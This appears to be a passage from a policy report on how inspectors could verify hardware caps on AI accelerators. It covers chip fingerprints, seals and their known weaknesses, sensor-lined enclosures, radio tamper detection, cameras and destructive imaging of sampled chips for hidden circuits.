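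Given these uncertainties, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring scheme that never depends on PUFs, seals or hardware keys as its only defence against counterfeits. Avoiding that dependence is harder with capped hardware, because the scheme relies on watching the machines' activity, which a cap is supposed to make unnecessary. Inspectors could instead combine a timing fingerprint with something outside the chip that the chip's firmware cannot control.

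### Surface texture and glued tags

The surface of each chip package has its own pattern of tiny pits, scratches and grains. Inspectors could photograph this pattern under a microscope at each visit and compare the images, without switching the chip on. Nobody appears to have published error rates for this method on accelerator packages. A heat sink usually covers the top of the package, so inspectors would have to remove it and clean off the thermal paste each time. Cleaning might scratch the surface enough to change the pattern.

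In a related method, the maker adds patterns to the chip. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes this for chips that carry data as light, which manufacturers are starting to place beside processors and switches. Unused areas of these chips would be filled with microscopic pillars whose size and spacing determine which colours they reflect. Measurements of test structures agreed well with simulations. The pattern could expose a counterfeit from another factory, but a maker that colluded with the host could print it again because it is part of the design.

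Added tags avoid that problem if their pattern is random and nobody can choose it. Their usual weakness is that someone can peel them off and stick them on another object. In *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (2024), Lee, Chen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the glue as the fingerprint. Their tag is a 4.2-square-millimetre chip, and the glue underneath contains metal particles about 0.3 millimetres across. A reader sends waves of about 263 gigahertz into the tag, which directs them into the glue along 16 paths and returns the reflections. Removing the tag disturbs the particles, which changes the reflections.

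Readings from different glue samples differed 3.6 times as much as repeated readings from the same sample, or 5.5 times after averaging. A neural network trained on 820 pairs of readings classified whether two readings came from the same sample. It made one mistake in 153 test pairs (99.34% accuracy). At that rate, inspectors checking 2,000 boards would get about 13 wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues call their data limited, and they pressed the tag's chip against interchangeable glue samples instead of gluing it to objects and trying to move it. The experiment therefore measured how well the tag distinguishes glue patterns but not how well it resists a skilled attacker. The reader must be within about 4 centimetres of the tag and within 10 degrees of the right angle, according to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*. Inspectors could manage this at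 a workbench but would struggle inside a packed server. Nobody appears to have tested the tag on an accelerator.

Glitter is a much cheaper way to get a random pattern. An inspector paints a spot of clear varnish containing glitter onto the board and photographs it. On the next visit, the inspector photographs it again, and software compares the flakes' positions. American laboratories developed a similar tag for missiles during the Cold War. Suppose a spot one centimetre square contains 100 flakes, and a match requires half of them to be within 0.2 millimetres of their recorded positions. By a rough calculation, an unrelated spot would pass by chance less than once in a trillion attempts, even after allowing for small errors in aligning the photographs.

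Glitter varnish suits an AI agreement because it is cheap and requires little trust from either side. A military would be suspicious of a foreign-made electronic tag near its processors, but it can examine the varnish and choose the bottle at random. The inspectors need to trust only their camera and stored photographs, not the chip's maker.

A host could still try to forge the spot or lift it off in one piece. A flat printed copy might pass in a single photograph, but real flakes lie at different angles and flash when lit from different directions, so inspectors should photograph the spot under several lighting angles. The varnish should be thin and brittle, and should stick to the board more strongly than it holds together, so that it breaks when someone tries to lift it. Repeated heating and cooling might also crack the varnish on an untouched board. Measuring how often that happens would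 be cheap, but there seem to be no published trials on accelerators.

### The same chip on a different board

Recognising a chip does not show that everything around it is unchanged. Laor and colleagues swapped the processors, which included the graphics hardware, between two identical desktop computers. Their classifier then identified each computer as the one its processor had come from, although no other parts had moved. This is the right result for identifying a chip, but it would not help an inspector check a board's wiring.

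A host could move a genuine chip to a new board, and any PUF inside the chip would still match. Some of the workshops that doubled the memory of RTX 4090 cards moved chips this way. If inspectors instead put an external tag on a module's heat sink, the host could keep the heat sink and replace the module beneath it.

Inspectors therefore need to bind the parts that the cap depends on to one another. If fixed circuitry inside the chip enforces the cap, a reliable chip fingerprint is enough to show that the capped chip is still there. If the cap consists of missing wires on the board, inspectors must bind the chip to the board. If a limiter in a network card enforces the cap, they must bind the card, the accelerators behind it and the chassis together, and check the cables separately.

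Replacing an accelerator's fast memory would usually mean rebuilding the package that it shares with the processor. An X-ray at the first visit would probably reveal such work. The solder joints between the package and the board might have a natural fingerprint, because they contain small gas bubbles in random places. Anyone who removes the package has to melt the solder, which rearranges the bubbles. Inspectors could compare X-rays of the joints from one visit to the next, although this too seems to be untested on accelerators.

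Modules plug into a server and have to come out for repairs, so bonding them permanently is impractical. A glitter spot painted across a mounting screw and the surface around it would show whether anyone had turned the screw. The parts can also check each other electronically. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting AI models from theft, requires accelerators to verify one another's identity before exchanging data, without trusting the host machine. As with an adjustable cap, such checks could bind a group of accelerators together as long as the keys and firmware remained secure. A device could also derive its key from the physical properties of several parts, so that replacing one would destroy the key. Some protective enclosures with a built-in PUF work this way.

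Binding parts together also makes legitimate repairs harder. If replacing a fan broke a tag, inspectors would have many broken tags to account for, so they should place tags only where the cap requires them. When an accelerator fails, the host would have to keep it until inspectors had matched it to its registry entry and marked that entry as retired. Inspectors would then test the replacement and enrol it as a new device. Without the failed part, they could not rule out that the host had reported a working accelerator as scrap and was using it elsewhere.

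## Seals, tamper-evident enclosures and monitored rooms

A test or a fingerprint describes a board only on the day inspectors visit. To protect it between visits, inspectors can seal the server's case, put the electronics inside a cover that senses intrusion, or monitor the room. If they do all three, an intruder has to get through the room, the cover and the seal without leaving a trace.

### How seals work

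A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a closure, so it does not have to be strong. Anyone can cut one off with pliers, but the next inspector will see that it is missing or broken. To defeat a seal, an intruder has to open the closure and then restore the seal or fit a copy, well enough that the inspector does not notice.

The simplest seals are passive, with no power supply. To seal a server, an inspector could thread a wire through holes in the lid and the chassis, then lock both ends into a small seal body with a unique identity. Nobody could then lift the lid without cutting the wire or opening the seal body. On the next visit, the inspector would check the seal's identity and examine the whole wire and the holes it passes through.

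A fibre-optic seal uses an optical fibre instead of a wire, because a cut fibre is hard to rejoin without affecting the light it carries. One passive version uses a bundle of thin fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade inside cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone into one end of the bundle then produces a unique pattern of bright dots at the other, which the inspector photographs for later comparison.

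Electronic seals send pulses of light through the fibre and record the time whenever the pulses stop arriving. A broken passive seal shows only that someone opened the case since the last visit, but an electronic seal can show that the case was open for twenty minutes on a particular Tuesday, which inspectors can compare with the host's repair log. However, an electronic seal needs a battery, and a military host may suspect that its electronics are being used to spy.

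### The seals that nuclear inspectors use

The nearest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors seal nuclear material, important equipment and the agency's own instruments. They verified 27,900 seals in 2021. A site with 2,000 accelerators in 250 servers, and two seals on each server, would need 500 seal checks for a yearly inspection, so 27,900 checks would cover about 56 such sites.

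Since the 1960s the agency's standard seal has been a wire loop closed by a metal cap. The inspector snaps a double copper cap onto a base, and both parts have unique markings on their inner surfaces. To check the seal, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and examine the markings. Each check uses up a seal, and the result comes only after the inspector has left the site.

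The agency is now replacing this design with the field-verifiable passive seal, a coin-sized device of aluminium and polycarbonate with unique patterns etched into its parts. It needs no tools, battery or maintenance. When an inspector attaches one, a handheld reader takes three reference photographs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On the next visit the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the images on the spot. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that it was still replacing the old seals gradually.

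Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, note that the metal cap seal had been in service for over 50 years and that newer materials made it possible to check seals in the field. An old seal is also a security risk because adversaries have had decades to study its design. An AI treaty that adopted an existing seal would start with that risk.

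The IAEA has also begun to replace its electronic fibre-optic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025. If the new seal signs its records with a private key, as its name suggests, the host can check them alongside the inspectors but cannot forge them.

Nobody appears to have tested these seals on accelerators. They would probably work, but a server can't stay closed for years the way a cask of spent fuel can. Every repair would break a seal, so inspectors would have to attend the repair, trust the host to fit a new seal, or accept a gap in the record.

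### How quickly people defeat seals

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent 15 years attacking seals. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarises results for 244 designs, from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones that cost 10,000 times as much. The team defeated all of them. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each design by one practised person using only low-tech methods.

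| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

A seal's price made almost no difference to how long it took to defeat. The correlation was 0.10, and each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds. Nuclear seals were defeated too. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that 19% of the 244 designs had a role in nuclear safeguards.

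The evidence that inspectors would have missed these attacks is weaker than the evidence on speed. Johnston's team developed 393 attacks and proved 7% of them in blind tests on the people who used or inspected the seals. Informal tests supported another 7%. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. The attack times also exclude practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack, but a state would have plenty of time for it.

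At a seals symposium in 2006, 71 specialists tried to tell which packages a college student had tampered with by low-tech methods. Statistically, they did no better than random guessing. The test used tamper-evident packaging, which is weaker than a good loop seal, but the specialists knew that some packages might be altered.

New Jersey officials responded to such findings by adding more seals to the state's voting machines. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* reports that poll workers were supposed to write down the serial numbers of the seals on ballot cartridges but forgot about half the time. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, criticised the machines' security as an expert witness in a lawsuit over them. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* reports that the state then added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw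 cap to each machine, which already had a plastic strap.

Appel found the new seals easy to defeat. In January 2009 the state abandoned them and chose others. Appel writes on the blog Freedom to Tinker that he defeated samples of all the replacements in a day or two, working in his basement. He had no laboratory and had never tried to defeat a seal before the case.

### Why training matters more than price

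Johnston's team judged that 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and that another 27% had feasible ones that were harder or more costly. Some countermeasures involved small changes to the seal, but most changed how people installed and inspected it. Inspectors need to know how their particular seal can fail, handle attacked samples, and practise finding the signs.

Johnston and Warner's rule is that a seal is no better than its "use protocol". The protocol covers the seal's whole life, including manufacture, shipping, storage, installation, inspection and disposal, as well as the protection of the recorded data. If the host could get access to unused seals in the inspectors' hotel, for example, the quality of the design would matter much less.

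Good inspection takes time. According to Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say*, a thorough check may mean removing the seal or comparing it with microscope photographs taken when it was attached. In the New Jersey case, Johnston estimated that inspecting the seals on the state's 10,000 machines would cost over $100,000 per election. That is about $10 a machine, which is tiny compared with the price of an accelerator, so the parties to a treaty could afford much more careful inspection than an election office can.

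Another advantage for treaty inspectors is that they could choose, attach and read the seals themselves. Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011) points out that election officials have a conflict of interest, because they look after the machines and also choose and train the people who check the seals. The public and the losing candidates need the assurance that seals are meant to provide, but have no part in the process.

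The host would distrust a foreign seal as it would a foreign tag, and might ask to take apart a few chosen at random. But its engineers would then have samples to study, which is how Appel began. Passive seals ease this problem because the host can examine them without destroying them. Inspectors could also change designs often and add their own random features on site, such as the glitter varnish that identifies a board.

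Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret showing that nobody has opened it and destroys that secret when opened. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to hide the sign. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would instead have to recreate the destroyed secret. The team built about two dozen prototypes. Johnston and Warner list several drawbacks, including battery life, false alarms and the difficulty of choosing sensors that an intruder cannot avoid.

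### Covers that contain a key

A seal on a lid cannot reveal whether a host has cut through another part of the case and repaired the hole. To detect that, designers line the whole enclosure with a conductive mesh of long, thin wires that zigzag across every surface. A circuit inside measures the wires' resistance, which rises if a wire is cut and falls if neighbouring wires short-circuit. The circuit can also measure capacitance, the ability of two conductors to store charge. Capacitance depends on the conductors' shape and spacing, so it changes when someone bends the cover or makes a hole near the wires.

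Enclosures with sensors already guard commercial cryptographic processors. A battery usually keeps the sensors running when the main power is off, and the device erases its keys if a measurement changes. Petrie and Aarne count four products from IBM and Private Machines that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

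Vincent Immler, Johannes Obermaier and colleagues worked on covers that need no battery. Their 2018 design, B-TREPID, is an envelope that acts as a PUF. Each envelope has its own set of capacitances, which supply a cryptographic key:

1. When the maker closes the envelope, a circuit inside measures the capacitances and converts them into a key. The device uses the key to encrypt its firmware and then forgets the key.
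2. Each time the power comes on, the circuit checks the mesh for cuts and short circuits.
3. If it finds none, it measures the capacitances again, reconstructs the key and decrypts the firmware.
4. If someone has damaged the envelope in the meantime, the capacitances are different, the key comes out wrong and the device can't start.

An intruder who opens the envelope while the power is off finds no stored key. Repairing the hole helps only if it restores the original capacitances.

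As with other PUFs, temperature and electrical noise also change the measurements. The circuit has to correct small errors or an undamaged device could fail to start, but if it corrects too many, it will also correct the changes caused by a drill. Suppose 16 wires cross 16 others, giving 256 capacitances. Cutting one wire could change all 16 values along it, and a circuit that corrected up to ten wrong values would be unable to recover the key. A hole that passed between the wires might change only two or three values, and the device would start normally. The mesh therefore has to be fine enough that any useful tool would hit a wire. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) and *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) analyze such covers mathematically.

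Petrie and Aarne see two limits to this approach for AI chips. Reconstructing a key can take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a running device would also need active sensors. And if breaking the cover only stops the firmware from decrypting, one leaked copy of the firmware would let the host run every opened accelerator. The second problem is less serious for a cap that inspectors check. If the accelerator's attestation key also came from the cover, an opened device running leaked firmware could not produce a valid report at the next inspection.

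### Enclosures designed for AI chips

The most detailed proposal for accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", a small auxiliary chip that checks and signs claims about how the owner uses the accelerator. The device would wipe its secret keys in response to an intrusion. It could optionally also destroy the accelerator by blowing many tiny fuses. The circuit that detects tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

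Petrie and Aarne describe other ways to destroy the chip. Charged capacitors could send an excessive voltage through it, which would suit existing boards because the chip would not have to change. A more experimental idea is to ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a mixture that burns very hot, on the chip's surface. A military would be reluctant to accept either method, since a false alarm could destroy its hardware during a crisis. Inspectors who only need to know whether someone removed a cap could omit the destruct mechanism and rely on the lost key.

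Nobody appears to have published tests of such an enclosure around a data-centre accelerator. Cryptographic processors are a poor guide because they use little power and rarely need repair, while accelerators run hot, exchange huge amounts of data and often fail.

Eight accelerators that each draw 1,200 watts, like Nvidia's B200, give off 9.6 kilowatts of heat. By a rough calculation, removing this heat with air that warms by 15 degrees takes about half a cubic metre of air a second. At 5 metres a second, the air needs an inlet and an outlet of about 1,000 square centimetres each, and neither can be covered by a solid mesh. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could monitor the foam's shape.

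Liquid cooling makes a sealed box much easier to build. Water that warms by 10 degrees would carry away the same heat at 14 litres a minute, which fits through a pipe about 15 millimetres across. The enclosure could also have its own closed liquid loop and pass the heat to the building's water through a metal wall, so that no pipe crossed the boundary. Power and data cables must still cross it, and the designer has to extend the mesh around each of them or accept a weak point.

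Repairs limit how many accelerators can share an enclosure. If 5% of accelerators need replacing each year, an enclosure with one accelerator has a 95% chance of staying shut for the year. One with eight has a 66% chance, and a 72-accelerator rack has only about a 2.5% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. If eight of the rack's 72 accelerators were spares, it would have about a 99% chance of staying shut for the year. The host would have to pay for the spares, and fans and power supplies would have to be outside the enclosure, where staff could replace them.

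A large enclosure would be quicker to design because it could fit a standard tray or rack instead of a particular board. But it would have more surface to protect, and one successful break-in would expose every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost is crucial for a cap on each accelerator, because a host would have to pay it thousands of times.

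### Radio waves inside a case

Radio waves offer a way to monitor a whole server without lining it with mesh. Inside a metal case, waves bounce off every surface, so the signal that travels from one antenna to another depends on the position of everything in between. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposed using this to detect foreign objects. Two antennas inside the case measure how strongly the signal arrives at each of many frequencies. The measurement at time t is

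H(t) = H₀ + ordinary drift + effect of tampering + noise,

where H₀ is the reference recorded when the system was known to be intact. An alarm sounds if the difference between H(t) and H₀ exceeds a threshold. According to Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, the original system protected an entire rack server and could detect needles less than a millimetre thick.

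Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested the idea on a working desktop computer. They drilled 250 small holes in the lid, and a robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through each one to a depth of 20 millimetres. With signals spread over 7 gigahertz of spectrum, the system detected the needle at all 250 positions. They set the threshold just high enough to avoid all false alarms in the same experiment.

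This sensitivity depends on the wide range of frequencies, because a needle in a given place disturbs only some of them. With a range of 20 megahertz, which would interfere less with other radio users, the system missed 77% of the needles. The group then tried adding a panel of 64 electronically controlled reflectors to change the path of the waves inside the case. At one frequency, the share of missed needles ranged from 36% to 70% across 50 random settings of the panel. A well-chosen setting therefore helps, but a narrow signal still misses many more needles than a wide one.

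The panel also makes tampering harder to hide. A host that built an exact copy of the server could learn what signal the antennas should receive and transmit a false one to cover its tampering. If the panel's setting changes unpredictably, the host doesn't know which signal to imitate. The inspectors would have to record a reference for each setting at the start and keep the sequence of settings secret.

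The main doubt is whether the signal is stable enough. Inspectors would need a reference that held for months, but temperature, humidity, vibration and moving fans all alter the signal, and the published trials on working machines are far shorter. Raising the threshold would prevent false alarms from slow drift but would let small intrusions through. Updating the reference regularly would avoid this trade-off, but a patient host could then make its changes in many tiny steps. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests they know of used only metal probes. A plastic tool or a glass fibre would disturb the waves less.

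Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues extended the principle to a whole room in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023). They placed a set of movable mirrors for radio waves inside the room and recorded the room's response for many arrangements of the mirrors. A remote inspector could later choose one of those arrangements and compare the new response with the recorded one. If someone had moved or removed an object, the responses would not match. The researchers designed the method for stored nuclear weapons but also suggested using it in data centres.

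This method is much easier to use in a weapons store, where nothing needs to move, than in a data hall with fans, doors and technicians. Inspectors could use it to monitor a room of working accelerators only while nobody was inside, and each repair would change the reference measurement. Metal server cases also block radio waves from outside, so a measurement of the room could show that a rack had moved but would reveal almost nothing about a board inside it. To check the boards, inspectors would need antennas inside the cases.

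### Cameras and guards

Cameras are better suited to a room where people work, because they only have to show who approached a rack and what they did there, not recognise a tiny change in a signal. The IAEA already runs cameras at nuclear facilities around the world and is automating the review of their images. By mid-2025 it had authorised deep-learning software at seven facilities in Canada, which greatly reduced the time inspectors spent reviewing footage. Cameras, electronic seals and other unattended equipment also helped the agency keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine when inspectors had difficulty reaching the sites.

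The agency sometimes monitors an area instead of sealing each object in it. Its laser curtain system detects anything that enters a defined space and can replace individual seals on stored casks. By the end of 2024, the system was operating at five facilities in four countries. A similar curtain across a row of racks could replace hundreds of seals, though inspectors would have to review the footage of every repair visit.

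Inspectors need to protect the cameras as carefully as the racks. Each camera should sign its images so that the host can't substitute old footage, and its case needs a seal. A host could also blame a gap in the footage on an accidental power cut. Batteries and a second camera on a separate power supply would make such gaps rare enough for inspectors to investigate each one.

Guards can respond to what a camera would only record, but they cost more. Keeping two inspectors on site for all 168 hours of the week takes about ten people, whose salaries are small compared with the billions of dollars a large military cluster costs. The arrangement is harder to accept politically, because the host would have foreigners permanently outside one of its most secret buildings. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such an arrangement when their inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants.

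### Finding links that nobody declared

These measures also help support the last of the inspectors' four claims, that no other route restores what the cap removed. A board can pass every test and still sit in a server with an extra network card, or in a rack with an undeclared cable. If a treaty limits a pod to 1 megabit a second, a single 400-gigabit optical cable carries 400,000 times that limit, so inspectors need to find every such cable.

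An enclosure makes the search manageable because everything that enters or leaves has to cross its surface. Inspectors can account for each opening instead of tracing every wire inside a rack. A well-designed pod might have openings for a power cable, two coolant pipes and one data cable that leads to the limiter. Inspectors would still have to look inside these openings, since an optical fibre is thin enough to hide in a coolant pipe or beside a power conductor.

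Before closing the enclosure, the inspectors would need to survey everything inside. They could photograph every port and compare the cabling with a diagram from the host, then unplug cables one at a time and confirm that the expected link, and no other, stops working. Reflectometry, which works on cables as well as on a board's traces, would reveal each cable's length and any unexpected junction. A device that splits off half the light in a fibre halves the light that reaches the far end, and an ordinary power meter can detect the drop. The inspectors could also seal or permanently plug unused ports.

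Hidden radios are harder to exclude, because a Faraday cage works only if its seams and cable entries are tight. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants inspectors to install sensors that detect suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers. The sensors would send the inspectors only an alarm, to protect the host's secrets.

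The survey is valid only until someone changes the cabling, and a technician can plug in a cable within seconds. While the enclosure stays shut, its mesh or seal protects the survey. If the host has to open it, inspectors need to watch the work or repeat the survey afterwards. Cameras would have to continuously cover any limiters and cables outside an enclosure.

### Whether sealed hardware can be left alone

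The designers of flexHEG hope that hardware could perform many of the functions of a trusted third party, so that states would not have to watch each other's data centres closely. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt for tamper evidence, especially since most data centres already have cameras. They accept that people can defeat some older seals but argue that it would be difficult to do this undetected on a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

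Johnston's figures weaken that argument where seals are the only protection. One practised person taking 43 seconds per seal could defeat a seal on each of 250 servers in about three hours. The host's main constraint would then be the work inside the servers, which depends on how the cap is implemented. Rewiring boards or altering silicon could take a large team many months, while loading different firmware or moving a cable takes minutes.

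Cankaya is more pessimistic. He regards seals and PUFs as helpful layers but thinks full assurance against a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, "if ever". A state with spare hardware can practise in private until an attack works reliably, and inspectors can never be sure what methods it has. His design therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards of different backgrounds will physically monitor the hardware for as long as it is in use. Inspectors would continuously monitor the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices those people touch and the cabling of the inspectors' own instruments. They would check seals only occasionally, on a random sample.

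Cankaya was writing about a system that monitors workloads, and he presents these points as his own judgement, informed by conversations with security experts. No experiment has tested either view on accelerators. But his argument about practice applies equally to capped hardware, and the record of seals supports it. Petrie and Aarne's own doubts about enclosures are consistent with it.

A treaty could still match the level of monitoring to the type of cap. Good seals and a few surprise inspections might be enough for a cap in fixed circuitry, while a firmware lock or a limiter at the edge of a pod would need continuous monitoring.

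## Taking sampled chips apart

Seals and cameras can show that nobody has touched an accelerator since the first visit, but the maker may have built a way around the cap into the silicon before then. Speed tests miss a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal, and an attestation report depends on start-up code that could conceal its own changes. The surest way to check for either is to open a chip and photograph its circuits. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can do it only to a sample.

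Inspectors have an easier task than most people who take chips apart, because they mainly need to compare the chip with a design or another chip and explain the differences. Competitors and intelligence agencies usually want to learn how an unknown chip works.

### From package to images

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuit designs from hardware. For a manufactured chip, the work usually goes like this:

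1. The laboratory removes the package. Acid dissolves plastic, and a milling machine can cut away a metal lid. With an accelerator, the laboratory would also have to separate the processor from the memory and the interposer.
2. It cuts through one spare chip to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of.
3. It delayers the other chips, removing one layer at a time with liquid chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions. The transistors lie at the bottom, under a stack of metal wiring. The surface has to stay flat, or the process eats into the next layer before anyone has photographed it.
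4. It photographs each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a fine beam of electrons across the surface. Each image covers a tiny area, so one layer can take thousands of overlapping images.
5. Software joins the images and lines up each layer with its neighbours. It then identifies the wires, the vias (vertical connections between layers) and the standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple logical operation.

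Mistakes in the early steps cause more mistakes later. Dust can hide a wire, and nobody can redo a botched polish on the same chip. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several copies of the chip, and that people still have to correct the software's output by hand. The equipment costs millions of dollars, so most practical work is for national security and supply-chain checks.

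Inspectors who only want to check the cells can skip the wiring by working from the back of the chip. The laboratory mills and etches away the silicon underneath until the pattern of each cell appears. This is much quicker, but it may not work on newer chips, because Intel's newest process runs power wiring across the back of the chip and other manufacturers plan to do the same.

Inspectors then compare the images with a reference. If they have the maker's layout file, which gives the position of every cell and wire, they can find anything the factory added or changed. Without it, they can use images of a trusted chip. The method in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) compares these with images of the suspect chip and marks the areas that differ. A colluding maker can defeat that comparison by putting the same hidden circuit in both chips.

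### The red-team study

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of this kind of inspection. The test used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, or nodes. One of the researchers had designed the chips, so the team had the layout files.

The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layout files instead, making ten changes for each chip at random positions. Some changes made it look as if the factory had put a working cell where the design had only filler, and others as if it had replaced one cell with another of a different type. The blue team imaged the real chips from the back and searched for mismatches without knowing where they were.

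| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Cells | 454,000 | 571,000 | 918,000 | 1,468,000 |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

Across the four chips, the blue team found 37 of 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues traced problems with 161 cells to dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, one speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team expected that a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips would improve the results.

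The equipment was a computer-controlled milling machine, a chemical etch and an electron microscope, all of which a treaty laboratory could afford. But the red team chose its changes at random, whereas a real adversary would choose the ones hardest to see.

### Changes that the images may miss

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images to find out what such an adversary could do. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias. This method found all 40 planted changes, including the three the original team had missed.

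Some cells with different functions have the same pattern of vias, so sharper images of the same kind would not tell them apart. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none. Most of these pairs had opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Dorschel and colleagues expect more such pairs at smaller nodes because cells become more regular as they shrink, but they examined only one 28 nm chip.

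To show the danger, they designed, but did not manufacture, a version of a small open-source processor in which swapping just two cells made every program run with full privileges. The same kind of swap could undermine a cap, since replacing a buffer with an inverter on the wire that carries a fuse's value would turn "off" into "on".

An ordinary speed test would expose that swap, because the link would always run fast. To pass both checks, the maker would need to add a hidden trigger, which takes many more cells and leaves more to find under the microscope. Imaging and speed tests are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

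Designers can also avoid the lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues banned the nine cell types involved from a 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A treaty could require this for future capped chips, but not for existing ones.

A factory can also tamper with a chip without changing the shapes of its cells, by altering the dopants, which are atoms added to silicon to control how it conducts. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors could permanently hold a gate's output at one value without changing the wiring or the transistors' outlines. They used this to weaken a random number generator. In a capped accelerator, a similar change could make the attestation key easy to guess, and no speed test would reveal it. *CRESS* (2026) describes another of their designs, which leaks an encryption key through the chip's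 power consumption. The factory would have to alter only one photomask, the stencil used to pattern a layer.

Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can detect such doping changes, which Becker and colleagues had thought it could not do. The differently doped areas were clearly distinguishable in their images because of an effect called passive voltage contrast. The microscope's beam charges the metal contacts above the transistors, and how quickly the charge drains away depends on the doping below, so some contacts look brighter than others.

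The technique described in the reply can detect dopant changes, but not easily. The laboratory has to stop removing material at the contact layer, just above the transistors, where the features are small. Dorschel and colleagues expect good dopant-sensitive images of an entire chip to be costly and difficult to obtain. Because imaging from the back etches silicon away, inspectors would probably need separate samples for back-side imaging and dopant imaging.

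### How far this is from an accelerator

The H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process, several generations beyond the smallest chip in the red-team study. Karadağ and colleagues compared the nodes in 40 papers on taking chips apart, most of which used chips between 180 and 28 nm. Another 39 papers did not name a node. Only four papers covered FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that leading chips have used since about 2012, and none covered the newer design now replacing them. The review concludes that nobody can properly verify chips from current nodes.

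Newer work at 7 nm does not fill this gap. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, defended 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best-defended layouts still had some weaknesses. But the contest used only design files, not manufactured chips, so it provides little evidence of what a microscope would find.

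Commercial laboratories can see more than the academic papers suggest. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights opened the processor of a new Huawei phone and established that a Chinese factory had made it on a 7 nm process. Ruling out hidden circuits takes more work than identifying a process, because the laboratory has to check every cell instead of imaging a few small areas.

The H100's size is as much of an obstacle as its fine detail. Imaging about 1 square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours, and the H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, a single layer would take three and a half years. If the H100's features are half as wide, the microscope needs four times as many pixels, and the time rises to 14 years. If the chip has 3 billion cells, the study's false-alarm rate at 28 nm would produce more than 700,000 false alarms.

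These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because imaging speed depends heavily on the settings. The University of Florida's lecture gives imaging times from minutes to almost 31 days for a chip 1.5 millimetres square. Even so, the figures show that inspectors cannot examine a whole accelerator the way the blue team examined its chips.

### Looking only at the cap

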